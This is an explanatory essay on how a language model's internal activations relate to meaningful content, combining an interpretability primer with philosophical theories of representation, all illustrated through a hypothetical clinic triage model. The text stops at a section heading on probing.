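# How an AI system's internal computation relates to content that people can act on

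## What happens inside an AI system, and what do people need to know from it?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a trained neural network has learned and why it produces the outputs it does. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Engineers write the procedure that sets these numbers from large amounts of data, but nobody writes the numbers themselves. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. The survey covers mechanistic interpretability, the part of the field in which researchers read the numbers a network computes while it processes an input, and sometimes change them.

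This work tries to find out how a network reaches its answers, which testing from the outside can leave unclear. Suppose a clinic uses a language model to sort messages from patients. A patient writes, "My chest has felt tight since breakfast and my left arm is heavy. Can this wait until Thursday?" The clinic's software adds "Is this message urgent? Answer Yes or No" and passes the text to the model. A "Yes" could come from a network that has learned which combinations of symptoms are dangerous, or from one that answers "Yes" whenever the word "chest" appears, even if the patient only has a chest cold. Both would answer "Yes" to this message, so nobody could tell them apart from that answer.

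The model in this invented case has 28 layers and holds 3,584 numbers for each piece of text at each layer. These are the dimensions of Qwen 2.5 7B, a freely available model that *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested on medical triage.

### From message to answer

A language model computes with numbers, so the software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. "Chest" might be one token and "breakfast" two. The model looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a vector, here a list of 3,584 numbers. At this stage the vector for "heavy" is the same whether the message is about an arm or a suitcase.

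The vectors then pass through the layers. Most current language models are transformers, in which each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector it receives. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream. An activation is the list of numbers that the network holds at one layer and one position while it processes an input.

Each layer makes two such additions. The first, attention, moves information between positions. For the token "heavy", the layer computes one vector that works as a query and compares it with a key vector from each token so far. It turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and adds a mixture of information from those tokens in proportion to the weights. In this way the activation at "heavy" can come to hold something about "arm". The other addition comes from a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which treats every position separately. It multiplies the vector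 by a matrix to get a much longer list, applies a simple nonlinear function (setting negative numbers to zero, for instance), and multiplies the result back down to 3,584 numbers. For layer ℓ, then:

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

The activation after layer 28 is the original token vector plus the outputs of 28 attention blocks and 28 MLPs.

The answer depends on the activation vector at the last position, just after the question. The model rescales this vector and multiplies it by a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary, which gives each token a score. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes this calculation as p = softmax(W · LN(h)), where h is the activation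 vector, LN is the rescaling and W is the matrix. If "Yes" scored 2 and "No" scored 1, and these were the only tokens, "Yes" would get a probability of about 73 percent. The model then draws a token from these probabilities, the last step in the path that Ferrando and colleagues trace in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024). For a longer answer, the model appends the token to the text and computes the next one.

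The running sum lets a researcher split the final gap between the "Yes" and "No" scores into contributions from the original token vector and each of the 56 additions. She subtracts the matrix row for "No" from the row for "Yes" and uses the difference to measure how far each vector pushes the answer towards "Yes". If she holds the rescaling fixed, the contributions add up to the gap. She might find that the MLP in layer 19 contributed 0.4 of a gap of 1.

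Some 2026 models do not use the single sum. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a wider stream made of several parallel vectors for each token. The model mixes these vectors with learned weights between layers and gives every layer one combined vector of the ordinary size. According to *Ablate and Rescue* (2026), most existing interpretability techniques assume a single stream and do not transfer directly to such models.

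### What the nurse, the auditor and the developer need

If the message and the question total 40 tokens, the clinic's model produces about four million numbers (28 × 3,584 × 40) while computing its answer. A researcher can inspect every one of these numbers, a level of access no neuroscientist has to a brain, but the people who depend on the system need information in sentences.

The nurse on duty must decide which patient in the queue to phone first. She could use a statement such as "the model marked this urgent because the patient reports both a tight chest and a heavy arm", because she can check it against the patient's message and what she knows about heart attacks. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example of a radiologist who needs to know whether a diagnosis depends on clinically relevant features, which she can't learn from a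 list of active pixels.

An auditor cares about how a model behaves across thousands of messages. For example, she may want to know whether it misses emergencies when patients write in a second language or play down their symptoms, which she can check by collecting messages of that kind. Regulators at the workshops behind *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (2025) similarly wanted to identify the situations in which a model does badly and the subgroups harmed as a result.

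The developer needs to know about a cause he can change. If he learns that the phrase "can this wait" lowers the urgency score whatever the symptoms, he knows which examples to add to the training data and what to test afterwards. Orgad and colleagues contrast this kind of legible finding with "layers 7 and 9 interact together", which is the kind that circuit discovery (the search for the parts of a network that produce a behaviour) now tends to supply.

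The clinicians at the medical-device workshops gave more weight to the data and the clinical considerations behind a system than to its working logic. So a nurse may have no interest in the model's internals as such, and an account of them will be useful to her only if its conclusion is in clinical terms and makes a difference to what she does. Orgad and colleagues count a decision as an action only if people would not have taken it without the finding. By that standard even the sentence about the heavy arm might fail, because most nurses would phone this patient after reading the message alone. The sentence would be more useful where the danger is easy to overlook, or where the model had answered "No".

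### Vehicle and content

Philosophers of mind have worked for decades on how a brain state can represent something, and the same question applies to how a list of numbers could amount to a statement about a patient. They begin by separating the vehicle of a representation, which is the physical or numerical state that does the representing, from its content, which is what the state represents. On a map, a blue line is the vehicle and the river is the content. In the clinic's model, the vehicle might be a direction in the activations of layer 20, and the content might be that this patient needs care today. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) adds that a representation has a function, which is to carry information about something outside the system and thereby drive appropriate behaviour.

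An internal state can be wrong only if it has content. A list of 3,584 numbers is not true or false in itself, but if it represents the patient as needing urgent care and the tightness comes from yesterday's press-ups, it misrepresents him. Someone who asks whether the model has understood the patient correctly is therefore asking about content, and describing the numbers alone won't answer her question.

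Interpretability researchers often use the word "feature" both for something inside a network and for something in the network's input. An earlier post by Williams, *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, collects examples from two influential papers. Olah and colleagues, writing about image classifiers in 2020, mostly use the word for things inside the network, as when they say that early layers contain features. But they also write of neurons that recognise "dog related features", which are parts of dogs. Elhage and colleagues, writing in 2022, mostly use it for things in the picture, such as the colour red, and occasionally for directions in activation space.

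Using the word "feature" in two senses can mislead the clinic. Suppose a researcher reports an "urgency feature" in layer 20. She may mean that the layer's activations for urgent and routine messages differ along a certain direction. Or she may mean that the model represents urgency, which is a much stronger claim, because the same direction could represent the presence of alarming words or the writer's anxiety. The three tend to occur together, and theories of content disagree about what would make the direction represent one rather than the others.

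Even people who use "feature" strictly for the vehicle mean different things by it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists single neurons, directions and components of circuits among the candidates, and attributes the ambiguity to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. Many researchers have moved from neurons to directions because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Barez and colleagues require a feature both to predict the presence of a concept and to causally affect the behaviour that goes with it. By that definition, the direction in layer 20 would not count as a feature just because it correlates with urgency.

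Knowing the vehicle and its content doesn't explain how the model computed them. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) distinguishes semantic interpretation, which identifies what a network represents, from algorithmic interpretation, which identifies the operations it performs on those representations. In the clinic example, whether layer 20 represents urgency is a semantic question, while how the model gets from "chest" and "arm" to urgency is an algorithmic one.

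### Reading and changing an activation

In the sense most useful for experiments, a feature is a direction in activation space that researchers treat as one unit of representation. In the clinic's model, it could be the direction in layer 20 along which the activations for urgent messages lie further out than those for routine ones.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property from a model's activations. A researcher could train one on layer 20 using a few hundred messages that doctors have labelled urgent or routine, then test how well it sorts new messages.

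An intervention is a deliberate change to an internal state, made to see how the output changes. The researcher might remove the urgency direction while the model processes the message about the heavy arm, and check whether the probability of "Yes" falls.

Steering means adding a chosen direction to a model's activations to shift its behaviour. The developer might add the urgency direction for every message so that the model misses fewer emergencies, but the model could then also flag requests for repeat prescriptions as urgent.

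The arithmetic is easy to do by hand if an activation has two numbers instead of 3,584. Suppose urgent messages average (3, 1) in layer 20 and routine ones average (1, 1). Subtracting the routine average from the urgent one gives the direction (2, 0). The message about the heavy arm has the activation (2.5, 4), which lies 2.5 units along that direction, so a probe with a threshold of 2 would classify it as urgent. Removing the direction from this activation leaves (0, 4), while adding it once to the original gives (4.5, 4). In either case, the later layers process the altered activation as they would one the model had computed normally.

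Steering a model through its activations works much better for some concepts, prompts and layers than for others, and it can weaken when the inputs change, as *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports from earlier studies.

### Four links from a number to a decision

A reading of the model's internals helps someone at the clinic to oversee the model only if four things are true together.

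1. The internal state carries information about the patient's condition.
2. The model uses that information as content, so that its answer changes in the way that fits what the state represents.
3. Someone has put the content correctly into human terms.
4. A person can make a better decision with the resulting statement than without it.

This list is hard to satisfy in full, even when each item looks fairly safe. A researcher who is 80 percent sure of each item, and whose doubts are independent, should be only about 41 percent sure of all four.

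A probe can appear to detect urgency even when the model's internal state contains no information about it. For example, doctors might have written the urgent training examples, while the routine ones came from real patients. The probe could then separate the two groups by distinguishing careful prose from hurried typing. The researcher might find that the model uses the direction the probe identified, and the nurse might act on the researcher's report, but the finding would be about writing style rather than urgency.

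A model can also contain information that it doesn't use. Barez and colleagues point out that an activation may contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer draws on. In the experiment by Basu and colleagues, for example, a probe separated hazardous cases from harmless ones almost perfectly, while the model's own answers caught 45 percent of the hazards. A nurse who heard that such a model "knows" which messages are urgent would expect its answers to reflect that. If the answer changes when a researcher removes the direction that the probe reads, that still doesn't show that the model uses the information, because crude damage to an activation can change an answer too. Williams and colleagues report that philosophers have proposed a stricter requirement, under which such a state counts as a belief only if it drives behaviour in a way appropriate to its content.

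The direction could also be real and in use, but track how alarmed the writer sounds instead of how urgent the message is. A researcher who labels it "urgency" would be right about most messages but wrong about the stoical patient who mentions a heavy arm in passing, and he is the one the nurse most needs to notice. Sometimes there may be no good label, since Barez and colleagues allow that a network may consistently use concepts people have no words for.

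A true, clearly worded statement can still fail to help anyone act. It may reach a nurse after she has already decided. A developer may learn exactly which phrase misleads the model but have no way to fix the problem without making other answers worse.

If a probe sorts messages well, the clinic can still use it as an alarm even if the model ignores the information the probe detects. Barez and colleagues defend probes on this ground, arguing that a safety filter can do its job of flagging danger without explaining the mechanism. The probe is then a second triage system that takes the first one's activations as input. It may help the nurse with her queue, but the auditor and the developer still do not know why the model answered "No".

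## What could make an internal state be about something?

Suppose the direction in layer 20 of the clinic's model does correlate with urgency. A man whose chest is tight from too many press-ups writes in, and the activation for his message lies far along that direction. A correlation gives no grounds for saying that the model's internal state was wrong about him. Smoke usually goes with fire, and when a machine at a concert makes smoke without a fire, that slightly weakens the correlation, but the smoke isn't wrong about anything.

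A theory that defined a state's content as whatever the state correlates with best would make error impossible. If emergencies and sore muscles both increase the activation, it correlates better with "an emergency or sore muscles" than with emergencies alone. Its content would then be the longer description, and its response to the message about the press-ups would count as correct. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* describes a similar difficulty. A theorist wants a mental state to mean dogs because dogs cause it, but it might also be caused by a blow to the head, which should not be part of its meaning.

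Metasemantics is the study of what makes a state or an utterance have the content it has. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, explains the term with the plus sign. The claim that "+" means addition belongs to semantics, and a metasemantic explanation might be that it has this meaning because of how a community uses it. A metasemantic theory of the direction in layer 20 would have to explain what makes it about urgency, if it is, in a way that counts the press-ups case as an error.

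### Information plus a history of selection

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols inside a computer could mean anything in themselves, apart from what people read into them. He called this the symbol grounding problem and compared it to trying to learn Chinese with only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where every entry leads to more symbols and never to the things they stand for. Language models compute with vectors, but vectors that connect only to other vectors seem to have the same problem. Coelho Mollo and Millière named this new version and proposed a solution in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023).

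They begin by separating five things that researchers call grounding. Referential grounding connects a representation to something in the world, as the word "Paris" connects to the city. The other four connect it to other representations or to content that someone has already fixed: sensory images and patterns of movement (sensorimotor grounding), related words (relational), the shared understanding of two speakers (communicative) or entries in a database (epistemic). Each of these four leaves open how the thing it connects to got its content. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that only referential grounding bears on the problem but maintains that the problem is still unsolved.

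Coelho Mollo and Millière draw on teleosemantics, a family of theories that explain content through function. The published version of their paper, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), sets two conditions for an internal state to be about something in the world. The state must carry information about that thing through a suitable causal relation to it, and a history of selection must have given the state the function of carrying that information.

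A state's function makes error possible. Evolution kept certain neurons in the brain's visual cortex because they tend to fire when there is an edge in the scene. If one of them fires when there is no edge, it has failed to do what evolution selected it for, so it misrepresents the scene. Smoke was not selected to indicate fire, so it can't misrepresent one.

Language models meet the information condition indirectly. People who write about heart attacks have had them, treated them or read what others wrote about them, so a causal chain runs from heart attacks through these texts to a model that learns from them. Most people who talk about enriched uranium have never been near any, yet their words refer to it. But people also have direct contact with many other things, while a text-only model depends on human writers for everything.

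The selection condition is harder to meet. In pre-training, the first and longest phase of training, a language model learns to predict the next token of existing text. A prediction succeeds if it matches the text, even if the text is false. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore rely mostly on fine-tuning, the further training that turns the model into a usable assistant. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank several answers to the same prompt by norms such as truthfulness and helpfulness. Engineers train a second model to predict these rankings, then adjust the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly.

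Suppose that before fine-tuning, two directions affect the clinic model's answer, one that follows alarming words and one that follows dangerous combinations of symptoms. On a message about a chest cold, the alarming-words direction pushes the answer towards "Yes", the raters mark that answer down, and the adjustment weakens the direction's influence. On the message about the heavy arm, the symptoms direction pushes the answer towards "Yes", and the adjustment strengthens its influence. After thousands of such rounds, the symptoms direction has its influence because it correlates with danger. It now meets the two conditions for having the function of carrying information about danger, so when the press-ups message activates it, it misrepresents the patient.

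A state with this function doesn't have to be reliable. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that prey animals may often represent a predator as present when there is none, because a needless escape harms them much less than a missed threat. A model that often makes things up could likewise have states that represent the world, though inaccurately.

Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more cautiously, that pre-training alone may sometimes be enough to make an internal state about something. For example, people can describe a tight chest in many more ways than there are conditions that cause one, so a network that infers the condition behind the wording can predict new text more efficiently than one that memorises sentences. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found directions in its activations that encode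 whether a square holds the current player's piece, the opponent's piece or nothing, and changing the activations along these directions changed the moves it predicted. Coelho Mollo and Millière expect pre-training alone to be enough only in limited domains, because ordinary text follows few rules as strict as those of a game.

In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) rejects the argument that fine-tuning is what gives a model's text meaning. Models such as GPT-3 wrote impressive text before anyone fine-tuned them, and that ability made people ask whether the text meant anything. Grindrod argues that it would be odd if a comparatively marginal procedure determined whether the text had meaning. Grindrod also doubts that pre-training is enough, and imagines a model that learns an elaborate artificial language in which no expression refers to anything. The model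 would presumably predict that language well, so good prediction by itself doesn't connect a system to a world.

The objection to fine-tuning is weaker than it looks, because a small change can give an existing thing a new function. If a school wires its lunch bell to a smoke detector, the bell sounds the same but now has the function of warning of fire. The artificial language shows that pre-training on text isn't sufficient in general, though Coelho Mollo and Millière can reply that their argument requires text about a world. They still need evidence about particular states. If pre-training created a direction and fine-tuning just happened to leave it unchanged, that direction would not have the function of tracking danger. To tell whether the clinic's direction has that function, a researcher would need to know why it survived training as well as what it correlates with now.

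*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) questions the value of referential grounding if it isn't evidence of understanding. Coelho Mollo and Millière do set aside understanding, knowledge and consciousness. An auditor checking whether the model's states are accurate can do the same, because a state only needs to have content in order to be accurate or inaccurate.

### Why a camera would not settle it

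Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that images and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding. Harnad, by contrast, proposed grounding symbols in sensory representations, and many people would expect a model to have better access to the world if it could see or move.

Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a brain implant, the sensorigraph, that records everything a person senses and every movement they make. Millions of people wear one from birth, and engineers train a network to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. The network would link the word "football" to the sight of a pitch and the movements of a kick, so it would have as much sensorimotor grounding as anyone could want. But it would still learn from recordings of other people's contact with the world, much as a language model learns from their sentences. The recordings contain far more information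 than text, but they treat this as a difference of degree.

Sensory input is therefore not enough to make an internal state about something. A network that takes in pixels may represent only patterns of pixels, unless training selects its states for the information they carry about the things in the picture. Attaching a language model to a robot body does not help either if a separate controller moves the limbs. Neither a camera nor a body is necessary if text can carry information about heart attacks and fine-tuning can select for states that carry that information.

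In a later post on the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss newer robot models that learn from images, language, joint positions and actions together. Training preserves some of these models' internal states because those states help the robot change its surroundings in the intended way. The models fit the selection condition well because of how they learned.

### A structure that matches the world

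A map represents a river partly because the lines on the paper have the same spatial relations as the things on the ground. Some philosophers think that internal states can represent in a similar way, when the relations among the states mirror those among the things they represent. On this view, a whole arrangement of activations represents, and a single direction gets its content from its place in that arrangement.

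Coelho Mollo and Millière collect evidence that language models contain such arrangements. Red is more similar to orange than to green, and English speakers may use the words "red" and "orange" together more often than "red" and "green", so a model could pick up part of the structure of colour from how people use colour words. Patel and Pavlick tested this in 2022 by giving GPT-3 some colour words with the numerical codes that screens use for them (red is 255, 0, 0) and asking for the codes of other colours. GPT-3 did well. It also learned directions such as "left" and "north" from a few examples in small grids of text characters, and could apply them after the researchers rotated the grid, which smaller models could not. Another group used the representations of several language models to recover information about the coordinates of cities and which countries share a border.

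Matching structure alone doesn't settle what an internal state is about, because matches are easy to find. Suppose the activations for messages from four patients lie along some direction in order of urgency: Ana, Ben, Cleo, Dev. There are 24 ways to order four patients, so about one in 24 unrelated properties would match by luck. Among all the properties of the messages, such as their length, the hour they arrived and the age of the writer, a few will probably fit as well as urgency does. Richer structures make a lucky match much less likely, but they can still match more than one thing. If the way people use colour words mirrors the relations among colours, a network that mirrors one also mirrors the other, and the match alone can't show whether the network represents colours or the use of colour words.

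*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) draws the same line between relational grounding, which concerns relations among representations, and referential grounding, which concerns things beyond the model. Iwan Williams argues in *Mind and Language* (2026) that structural correspondence alone can't ground content about the world. A system would also have to exploit the correspondence in a way that explains its success at a task. Williams sees a further difficulty for language models, whose tasks seem to begin and end with text. If that difficulty can be answered, structural correspondence could give them content about the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière likewise think that something more must tie part of the network of representations to this world, since indefinitely many such networks are coherent.

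### SmartCredit

*Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever, 2021) discusses content using the example of Lucie, a bank customer who applies online for a mortgage. A neural network called SmartCredit gives her a credit score of 550, which is too low. When Lucie asks what the 550 means, the bank tells her it represents how creditworthy she is. She then asks what makes it mean that, and how the score results from other meaningful considerations inside the program.

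The bank shows her all of SmartCredit, which has ten layers of 128 neurons each, joined by about 150,000 weighted connections, and her own data, which is a list of about 100,000 whole numbers. She points to a neuron in the middle, whose output begins with the number 13,483, and asks what that number means about her. The bank replies that it means nothing by itself. It also explains that programmers trained SmartCredit on millions of old cases, each with the score a human credit assessor had given, and that the program adjusted its weights until its outputs came close to those scores. With different training data, the same starting program could have learned to judge people's political affiliation or favourite films.

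Cappelen and Dever defend externalism, the view that what a state or an output means depends partly on facts outside the system. They start from the idea that the outputs of SmartCredit, the program in their example, are about credit risk because of the program's causal history. The starting network was not about credit, and a person could not tell from the arithmetic alone that the finished one is.

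Cappelen and Dever also think that existing externalist theories are too closely fitted to human beings. On Saul Kripke's theory of names, for example, a speaker who says "Aristotle" refers to Aristotle because a chain of uses leads back to when someone first gave him the name. But each speaker in the chain must also intend to refer to whatever the previous one referred to, and SmartCredit probably has no intentions. Cappelen and Dever want to remove such human-specific assumptions and keep a more abstract kind of anchoring that a machine could have even though its make-up and abilities differ from ours and it had no childhood. They suggest choosing between the resulting theories by how much knowledge each would let an interpreter gain from the system.

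If externalism is right, a complete record of the clinic model's activations might not be enough to establish what they represent. Two networks could have the same weights and activations but differ in content because they learned from different things. An interpretability researcher would then need the training records as well as the weights.

The training history may still not settle what a state represents. SmartCredit learned to match the scores of human assessors, who were trying to judge creditworthiness and sometimes got it wrong. Suppose the assessors were prejudiced against people who like French films, as Lucie does. Her score of 550 may be accurate if it represents what an assessor would have said, but wrong if it represents her creditworthiness. The same problem affects fine-tuning for truthfulness, because raters can reward only what they believe to be true. If the doctors who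 rate the clinic model's answers share a mistaken view about back pain, training will select for states that match the doctors' beliefs. A teleosemanticist can say that the ultimate function was to track the truth, but only by counting the raters' purpose as part of the selection.

### Meaningful words without mental content

Grindrod believes that most of this discussion applies the wrong kind of theory. Some metasemantic theories explain how mental states get their content, and others explain how words do. A language model produces words, so Grindrod sets aside whether anything inside it has mental content and asks whether it meets the conditions for using words meaningfully.

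The philosopher Gareth Evans proposed one such theory. He held that for each name, a community maintains a practice of gathering information about the thing named. Producers deal directly with the thing and can add to the information. Consumers rely on information others have gathered when they use the name, as everyone now does with "Aristotle". Grindrod counts language models as consumers because they use names appropriately, answer questions about the things named and can rephrase the answers, though unlike people they are never producers.

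A second theory, by Ruth Millikan, explains a word's meaning by the reasons people keep reproducing it. A word has a function that serves both speaker and hearer, and a new use is meaningful if that function helps explain why it occurred. An ant that happens to trace a sentence in the sand has not used the sentence, because the function of the words played no part in where the ant walked. A language model has learned, from a huge number of past uses, what led people to choose one word over another. Grindrod argues that the function of the words therefore helps explain the model's output, but would not help explain the output of a crude program that looked only at the previous word.

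Ambiguous words are a difficulty for this approach. A speaker who says "bank" usually means either a river bank or a place with money, and their intention seems to decide which. Evans himself required speakers to intend to take part in a particular naming practice. Grindrod drops that requirement and points to another proposal, in which later events, such as how the conversation continues, can settle what a word referred to.

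If Grindrod is right, the clinic model's "Yes" can mean that the message is urgent even if no internal state represents urgency. The nurse can take the answer as a claim in English and check it against what happens to the patient. But the researcher can't infer what the activations represent from what the answer means, because the word gets its meaning from how English speakers use it. An activation in layer 20 has no such shared use, so any content it has needs a separate explanation.

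### Interpretation from scratch

In the 1970s the philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis asked how one could work out what a stranger thinks and means without knowing either in advance. Davidson called the task radical interpretation, and allowed the interpreter only the stranger's behaviour as evidence. Lewis, in a 1974 reply, supposed that the interpreter knows all the physical facts about a man called Karl and must work out from them his beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his words.

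Chalmers adds a version for computers, in which the interpreter starts with the computational facts and relevant facts about the system's environment. For a neural network, the computational facts include its structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history. Lewis admitted that interpreting Karl this way was not a real-life task, because nobody has that much information about a brain. Chalmers notes that researchers can come close to having that much information about an AI system.

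The choice of evidence makes a difference. Suppose the clinic's model answers "Yes" to a message about a chest cold. Perhaps it has mistaken the cold for an emergency. Or perhaps it has classified the cold correctly, and training has given it the goal of flagging anything that mentions the chest. An interpreter with only the answer can't tell these apart, and further answers may fit both stories for a long time. Someone who can also see the activations has a chance of finding out how the model classified the cold before it answered. (Whether such states amount to beliefs and desires is a separate matter.)

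The interpreter still needs principles for assigning content to numbers, and Chalmers finds two kinds in most theories. Information principles concern what causes a state, so a state represents cats if it correlates with cats under the right conditions. Use principles concern what the state causes, so a state represents cats if it drives processing and behaviour directed at cats. Researchers already apply the first kind when they train a probe and the second when they intervene on an activation. Information principles work better for perception than for abstract ideas such as addition or democracy. Use principles work better for abstract ideas but often don't settle which of several contents a state has. Many philosophers now combine the two.

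Chalmers acknowledges that nobody has a complete theory of what makes an internal state be about something, and without one, even perfect records of a system's computation would not be enough to interpret it. Critics may also think the approach attributes content too easily. Chalmers accepts that a thermostat plausibly represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of 70. He calls such states generalised attitudes, which don't require a mind. Anyone who doubts that thermostats have even these attitudes will want a further condition before attributing content to a language model.

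### Is all the content on loan from human readers?

A printed "550" or a blue line on a map means something only because people use it in a certain way. Philosophers call this derived content, and contrast it with the original content that thoughts seem to have whether or not anybody interprets them. Sceptics hold that everything in a language model has derived content at best. In their view, the model's outputs mean what readers take them to mean, and a direction in layer 20 is "about urgency" only because a researcher has decided to read it that way.

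John Searle gave the best-known argument for scepticism in 1980. He imagined a person who reads no Chinese sitting in a room and following written rules for matching Chinese symbols with other Chinese symbols. People outside receive sensible replies, but the person in the room understands none of them. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding. Harnad had a narrower worry, about meaning in systems that process symbols by rule. He hoped that neural networks connected to the senses might help, but Grindrod reports that Harnad still thinks language models suffer from the symbol grounding problem.

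Emily Bender and Alexander Koller adapted the argument to language models in 2020. In their thought experiment, two castaways on neighbouring islands exchange messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A brilliant octopus taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns of the signals. Then it cuts the cable and answers one castaway itself. Its messages may look right, but they seem to mean nothing, because the octopus has never encountered what the signals describe. Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intent, and argue that nobody could recover the intent from the form of the text alone.

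Part of their case was a prediction that the octopus would fail when a castaway asked how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière think the plausible answers language models now give to such questions count against this prediction. In Coelho Mollo and Millière's version of the story, the castaways never notice the switch, so the case rests only on the intuition that the messages mean nothing.

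Grindrod disputes the inference that a system trained only on text can't learn meaning. Statistical analysis often recovers variables that nobody wrote into the data. In an early family of word vectors, the offset from "man" to "woman" was roughly the same as the offset from "king" to "queen", although no label in the training text marked any word as masculine or feminine. This shows that text reveals more about meaning than the octopus story suggests, but not that the vector for "queen" connects to any queen. The non-sceptic needs a theory such as teleosemantics to explain that connection.

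Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that a language model couldn't have acquired its content without human beings, but this doesn't show that the content is only borrowed. People also acquire most of their words from other people, and nobody concludes that a student's thoughts about uranium belong to the teacher. How a state acquired its content is a separate question from whether it now has that content independently of any interpreter.

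Suppose the clinic connects the model directly to an ambulance service and nobody reads its scores any more. The press-ups message moves the model's internal state far along the urgency direction, and an ambulance sets off. A teleosemanticist would say the state was wrong about the patient, because training selected it for occurring when there is danger. A sceptic would say it was wrong only by the standard of the people who set the system up, like a badly calibrated thermometer. Both would repair the system, but they disagree about what a researcher does when she labels the direction "urgency". The teleosemanticist thinks the state has content of its own, so her label can be false even when everybody finds it convenient, whereas the sceptic thinks the content comes from people and her label helps to create it.

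Two readers raised sceptical objections in comments on Coelho Mollo and Millière's Brains Blog post. Wolfgang Stegemann argued that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it, and that more complicated causes change nothing in principle. His objection mostly doesn't apply to the post, which attributes content to language models but expressly denies that content implies understanding. Wojciech Kryszak's example is harder to dismiss. Engineers also tune the internal states of a simple feedback controller, such as one that holds a motor at a steady speed, because those states guide successful behaviour. If that gives a language model content, it seems to give the controller content too. A teleosemanticist can accept this result, as Chalmers does with the thermostat, but then "represents" means much less than most people take it to mean.

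### What any account has to deliver

Coelho Mollo and Millière allow that the right metasemantics for neural networks may differ from the theories they borrowed, and that a network's content may not match human concepts. Even so, they expect any good account to separate content from mere correlation, and they name three things it must provide to do so. The other theories have similar requirements but meet them in different ways.

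An account of what an internal state represents has to allow for the state being wrong. A researcher who thinks that the direction in layer 20 represents urgency should be able to describe, before she looks at more activations, a message that the direction would misrepresent. If she instead revises the content to fit every surprising activation, she ends up again with "an emergency or sore muscles", and those activations no longer count as errors.

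An account of what a state is about also has to identify the vehicle, which is the state that carries the content. If someone says "the model represents urgency", the vehicle could be a direction in one layer, a pattern spread over several layers, or the arrangement of all the activations for different patients. Many current systems combine a language model with a memory, a search tool and other programs. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the content in such a system belongs to the model, to one component or to the whole system over time. If the clinic's software looks up a patient's heart condition in a database, the state that represents the patient as being in danger may not be entirely inside the network.

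An account of what an internal state represents also has to predict what happens when someone changes that state. If the direction represents urgency, pushing the activation further along it should make the model advise a call today as well as answer "Yes", and should do so as readily for a calm message in Portuguese as for a frightened one in English. If the direction represents alarming words, the same push might make the model describe the message as frightened without changing its medical advice.

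## How can one tell that a model uses the information found inside it?

A researcher at the clinic has a probe that reads urgency from layer 20, and she wants to know whether the model's "Yes" or "No" depends on what the probe reads. She can't determine this from the answers alone. *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability* (Grzankowski, 2024) compares language models to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do sums by tapping his hoof but was picking up unintentional cues from his handler and the crowd. Similarly, a probe can be right about urgency for reasons unrelated to how the model produces its answer.

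### Training and scoring a probe

Suppose the researcher has 600 messages that doctors have labelled urgent or routine. She runs each through the model and saves the activation at layer 20 for the last position. She sets 200 of these activations aside for testing and trains the probe on the other 400, keeping the model's weights fixed.

A linear probe has one weight for each of the 3,584 numbers in the activation, plus a constant. It multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the results and the constant, and converts the total s into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)). For activations with only two numbers, the weights might be 2 and 0 and the constant −4. The message about the heavy arm, whose activation is (2.5, 4), then gets a total of 1 and a 73 percent probability of being urgent.

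During training, the probe's penalty for each message is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct label. This penalty, called the cross-entropy loss, is 0.31 here if the doctors labelled the message urgent and 1.31 if they labelled it routine. The training program adjusts the weights a little at a time to lower the average loss over the 400 messages. The researcher then scores the probe on the 200 messages it hasn't seen, usually by the share it gets right. If the property is a quantity, such as a temperature, the usual score is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe no better than guessing the average every time.

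Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, give this procedure a precise meaning. They treat probing as a way to estimate mutual information, which is how much the activation reduces uncertainty about the label:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

H(Z) is the uncertainty about the label Z before seeing the activation h, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing it. If the label is whether a message is urgent, and half of the messages are, H(Z) is 1 bit. Apart from sampling error, a probe's average loss on new messages can't be lower than H(Z | h), so a loss of 0.2 bits means that the activations hold at least 0.8 bits of information about urgency.

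A high score therefore shows that a probe can extract urgency from the activations, but the later layers may not use it. The score also doesn't show that the model has done much processing. The model computes the activations from the message, and no computation can add information about the label that its input lacked (the data-processing inequality), so all 0.8 bits were already in the patient's words. A powerful enough probe might extract them from layer 1 by learning to do the triage itself.

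### Random labels and erased properties

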